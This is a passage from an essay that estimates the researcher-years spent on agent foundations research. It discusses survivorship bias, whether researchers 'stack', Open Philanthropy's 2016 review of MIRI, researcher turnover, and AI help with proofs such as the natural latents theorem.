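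Nobody can yet divide the question of what an agent is among twenty research centres, because we first have to find out what its parts are. In the classification of finite simple groups, a young mathematician could pick up a case and make a useful contribution once Gorenstein had divided the problem into cases. Before that, adding people probably helped much less. If somebody found a similar plan for agent foundations, a comparison with large projects would start to make sense.

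McAleese knew that much depends on the choice of comparison. He mentioned Isaac Newton, working alone on gravitation, and the Apollo programme as two extremes.

### The small fields that nobody counted

The table has a serious bias toward fields that succeeded. If the six founders of computability theory had failed, few people would remember that they had tried, and nobody would be estimating how long they spent.

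Suppose that a hundred small groups each spend 100 researcher-years on a fundamental question, and that five of them answer it. Historians write about those five. A reader of the histories will conclude that 100 researcher-years is enough, but a new group's chance of success is only 5%. The effort behind each success, including all the failures, is

$$\frac{100 \times 100}{5} = 2{,}000 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

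Failed fields exist, although they are hard to count. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are knotted rings in an invisible fluid that fills space. Some of the best physicists in Britain worked on the idea for about two decades before giving it up. It's now remembered mostly for leading to the first tables of knots, which mathematicians found useful.

The unresolved fields in the table do not correct this bias, because all of them are large. String theory and academic decision theory have conferences, professorships and surveys, which provide enough evidence for a count whether or not the fields succeed. Small fields leave such evidence mainly when they succeed. The table would therefore make small fields look more productive than large ones even if size made no difference. If agent foundations fails, it will be one of the small, failed fields that are missing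 from the table.

### How much effort does such a problem need?

A small group can sometimes settle a basic concept in a few years, so 136 researcher-years is not obviously too little to expect results. But the foundations of a subject can also remain unsettled after tens of thousands of researcher-years. These cases show no sign of a threshold above which a field can expect to succeed.

One can say slightly more by treating the effort required as unknown. Suppose that the central problem of agent foundations can be solved, and that the effort it needs lies somewhere between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, a range that covers every case in the table. Suppose also that each tenfold step within that range is equally likely. Then the chance that researchers would have solved it after *T* researcher-years is

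$$\frac{\log_{10}(T/10)}{4}.$$

If the problem is soluble, the middle count of 136 gives a 28% chance of having solved it by now. The narrow count gives 20% and the wide count gives 34%, so the choice of count matters surprisingly little. After 10,000 researcher-years, the chance would be 75%, and continued failure would be much more worrying.

The lower end of the range matters a lot, and selection affects it most. If quick successes like computability theory are so rare that the range should start at 100 researcher-years instead of 10, the chance of success by now falls from 28% to 4%. The lack of a solution would then be almost no evidence against agent foundations, but only because such problems would usually take far more work than this one has received.

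We can use the same model, again starting from 10 researcher-years, to roughly estimate the chance that more work will solve the problem. Given that nobody has solved it after 136 researcher-years, the chance of a solution by the time the total reaches 1,360 is about 35%. At the current rate of 17 researcher-years annually, the total would reach 1,360 almost at the end of the century.

These percentages depend on assumptions that we cannot test against the historical cases. The most important is that the problem has a solution. Computability turned out to have a simple and natural definition, but we cannot infer from its history whether agency has one too.

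## What does a count of researcher-years leave out?

Adding up researcher-years treats them as interchangeable. Thirty people who work for one year count the same as one person who works for thirty, and a beginner's year counts the same as an expert's. The total also leaves out the mathematics that AI systems have begun to do.

### Do researchers stack?

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer follows their own intuition in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano don't speed each other up, John Wentworth doesn't speed up either of them, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlaps with none of theirs. Soares allows for exceptions, such as Kosoy's collaboration with the pseudonymous Diffractor, and he guesses that good support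 could roughly double a leading researcher's speed. But he had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to work in the same direction, and every attempt had failed.

He doesn't think anyone is doing something wrong, because there are many possible approaches, few people have an intuition worth following, and two such people will rarely have the same one. He worries about the effect on timing, which he illustrates with a toy model in which every line of research succeeds, but only after 30 years of study. If thirty people each spend a year on a different line, they put in 30 researcher-years and nobody is more than a thirtieth of the way there. One person who spends 30 years on a single line solves the problem with the same number of researcher-years.

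Soares admits that the model is crude and that real lines differ in length, so more people should help at least a little. One commenter pointed out that they could help a lot. Suppose that the time a line needs is random, with an average of 30 years, and that a breakthrough is equally likely in every year. The chance that at least one of *n* people succeeds within *t* years is then

$$1 - e^{-nt/30}.$$

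This depends only on *nt*, the number of researcher-years. It is 63% whether thirty people work for one year or one person works for thirty, so researcher-years would be the right measure of effort.

This version implausibly treats someone who has studied a problem for 29 years as no closer to solving it than a beginner. Another commenter suggested that each line of research might need some minimum time before it can succeed. The last column of the table assumes that nobody can succeed in the first five years, and that success then takes another 25 years on average.

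| How people divide 30 researcher-years | Every line takes exactly 30 years | Success equally likely every year | Five-year minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 person for 30 years | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 people for 10 years | 0% | 63% | 45% |
| 30 people for 1 year | 0% | 63% | 0% |

The last column seems the most realistic. If it is roughly right, researcher-years are a reasonable measure only when people stay with one line of research for a long time.

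All three versions assume that every line would eventually work. Several commenters thought it more likely that most lines lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which until somebody has tried them. Suppose that only one line in ten can succeed, again after 30 years. One person has a 10% chance of having picked a good line. With thirty people on thirty lines, the chance that at least one of them has is

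$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

In this model, adding people makes success much more likely, but the answer still takes 30 years and now requires 900 researcher-years.

Newcomers can also build on earlier work. One commenter said that the first people in a field have to look into every obvious idea themselves, whereas later ones can read what happened and start in a better direction. Another partly blamed forum culture for how little of this researchers do, because people enjoy inventing their own formalisms and readers reward them for it. Academics usually have to build on earlier work to get published. If culture is the cause, researchers could build on each other's work more than they have so far. A less hopeful commenter thought that new fields typically need 20 to 30 years before a younger generation seriously criticises the founders' ideas, and knew of no field that had sped this up.

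If Soares is mostly right, the middle total of 136 researcher-years overstates how thoroughly anyone has tried any one idea. Kosoy's agenda has had about 18 researcher-years, and Wentworth and David Lorell's work about 11. MIRI's 43 were spread over several problems. MIRI is only 26 years old, so none of its lines of research can have been studied for 30 years.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

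A count of time also doesn't measure how good the research is. In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research before deciding how much money to give it. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part in the review, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

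With one or two exceptions, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It compared the total reviewed output with that of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years", and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered.

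MIRI (2016) replied that most of the criticisms were reasonable, but that the reviewers had underrated two of the papers. One gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them. The other gave a way to learn patterns, such as how often each digit appears in pi. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) agreed that neither was very compelling alone. He was interested in the pair because the simplest methods for the two tasks were incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, the fifth result, because MIRI had not yet written it up.

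Soares had predicted much of this before the reviews, when he gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call the first paper good and an 8% chance for the second. His reply was therefore not just an excuse he thought of afterwards, but someone who knew that the papers were weak would have made the same prediction.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was about to donate to MIRI, thought the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) found it plausible that the output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics PhD students at Oxford, but thought the wording implied a much lower standard. He also argued that it takes real work to state a vague problem precisely, even if the solution is then easy. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers, answered that the reviewers had considered this too. One, for example, had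 asked why the first paper's central property was the right one to want. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the reviewers had paid significant attention to such questions.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended another $3.75 million over three years. One of its main reasons was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. It was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions.

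Open Philanthropy's "1-3 years" describes MIRI's output, so it isn't an independent estimate of the time MIRI had spent. By the estimates used here, MIRI put about 7 researcher-years into agent foundations between January 2015 and June 2016, more than twice the top of that range. Open Philanthropy looked at only five results and asked MIRI to favour newer staff when choosing them. One of the five was by Kosoy, whose time doesn't count towards MIRI's 7 researcher-years. Nobody reviewed the ideas that went nowhere, although they took time as well.

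Judgements of output can also change long after the work is done. Logical induction made the two earlier papers look more useful, but it didn't change how long they had taken to write. Yudkowsky expected the ideas that eventually matter for safe AI to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, which would seem obvious to any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years. If so, an outsider could mistake five researcher-years of work for an afternoon's. This view is convenient for an organisation with few results, since it makes almost any lack of results compatible with deep thought. Still, it shows that one can't work out the hours from the papers.

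### Experience and turnover

Kosoy's group and the small grant-funded projects have contributed similar amounts to the middle count, 18 and 15 researcher-years. But Kosoy has worked on the same agenda for about ten years, while many of the small projects ended after a year or two.

Suppose that everybody who enters the field needs *a* years to learn the background, and then stays for *L* years in all, including the time spent learning. Out of a total of *T* researcher-years, the time left for original research is

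$$T\left(1 - \frac{a}{L}\right).$$

If new researchers spend their first six months learning the field, 30 researcher-years from people who stay for one year include 15 years of original research, while 30 from people who stay for ten years include 28.5. If learning takes a full year, the figures are 0 and 27.

The estimates only partly account for this. Interns and fellows count at half weight, but a new employee or grant recipient counts in full from the first day. Counting the small projects at half weight too would reduce their 15 researcher-years to 7.5 and the middle total to about 129.

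People also keep getting better after they have learned the basics. Judged by experience, MIRI's agent foundations team became much stronger over time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy noted that most of the research staff were fairly recent hires, so it was largely judging people who were fairly new to the field. By the time the team left in 2024, Scott Garrabrant had been at MIRI for about eight and a half years and Abram Demski for about seven, which together is more than a third of MIRI's 43 researcher-years.

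When people leave the field, some of what they know goes with them. One commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory and promised to write up an idea discussed there. They could explain it fairly easily at a party but got completely lost trying to write it down, and concluded that "an awful lot of what MIRI knows seems to me folklore". A cumulative count still includes the time spent on such ideas, even if nobody still working in the field can use them.

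Long careers also have disadvantages. Someone who has spent ten years on an approach may be the last to notice that it doesn't work, and a field with no newcomers will try fewer ideas, so weighting each researcher-year by the researcher's experience would not give a better total. Still, two fields with 136 researcher-years each could differ greatly in skill.

### Work done by AI systems

By late 2026, AI systems prove major theorems, so a count of researcher-years leaves out some of the work that goes into mathematical research. The clearest example in agent foundations comes from Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural abstractions.

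A natural latent is, roughly, a summary of everything that two parts of a system have in common, which one can work out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas is a standard example, since one can measure it in any part of the container. A natural latent can be stochastic, meaning that it involves randomness, or deterministic, meaning that the data fix it completely. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists that is not much worse. They spent most of four months on a proof and announced it in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw that invalidated the proof.

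In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof after about a month of experimenting with AI models. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted it. If both people worked full-time on the first attempt, and Lorell did on the second, the human time was at most

$$2 \times \frac{4}{12} \approx 0.67 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{12} \approx 0.08 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

The failed attempt adds about eight times as much to the total as the successful one. Lorell already knew the problem well, so this ratio isn't a clean measure of how much AI helps. Another researcher had tried much the same thing with AI and given up, after prompting a model for about two weeks alongside other work and then pushing it for another week to produce a formal proof.

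Lorell's theorem guaranteed only that the deterministic summary's errors were at most 1,771 times as large. Other people then used AI models to bring that factor below 7, and one of them gave a computer proof that it cannot be as low as 2. One contributor said they had spent "so many tokens (not much of my own time)" on the problem. Tokens are the units of text in which AI companies measure use of their models. This later work adds very little to a count of researcher-years.

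People still had to choose the conjecture and check that the AI had proved the right statement. One researcher had written a formal version of the conjecture without AI before the new proof appeared, and confirmed that the proof covered it. People also still have to understand the result. Lorell did not think the proof was fit for humans to read, and wanted a simpler one. The field's purpose is to understand agents, so a correct proof that nobody can follow is only part of what researchers want.

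Other theoretical work from 2026 also used AI. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which models conflicts between a person's present and future selves, acknowledges "substantial AI assistance" with its mathematics. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which its author presented in several versions at Google DeepMind, credits language models with helping to draft the text and to develop and check proofs. That paper may fall outside all three counts. The non-profit Resolution, formerly Sequent, is investing heavily in automated research. Its founders expect theory to make automation easier by giving them better ways to tell which automated research is promising. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many agent foundations researchers use AI in these ways.

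How much effort the count misses depends on which parts of research AI can do. Anthropic (2026) reports a point from the mathematicians behind First Proof, a set of research problems for testing AI, that most research consists of working out what the question is. If AI does a fraction *f* of a researcher's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, each researcher-year is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

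of the old kind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that proving and checking take up 40% of the time and AI makes them ten times faster. Each researcher-year is then worth about 1.6 old ones. Applied to everyone in 2026, this would raise the year's work from 17 to about 27 researcher-years and the middle total from 136 to about 146.

On these numbers, AI has made little difference to the cumulative total so far, because people did most of the work before AI was much use. Even if AI did the proving and checking instantly, a researcher-year would be worth only about 1.7 researcher-years without AI. That limit would not apply if AI could also find the right questions. The formula also assumes that AI only speeds up work people would have done anyway, so it does not apply to agents that work through hundreds of conjectures no person would have had time to try.
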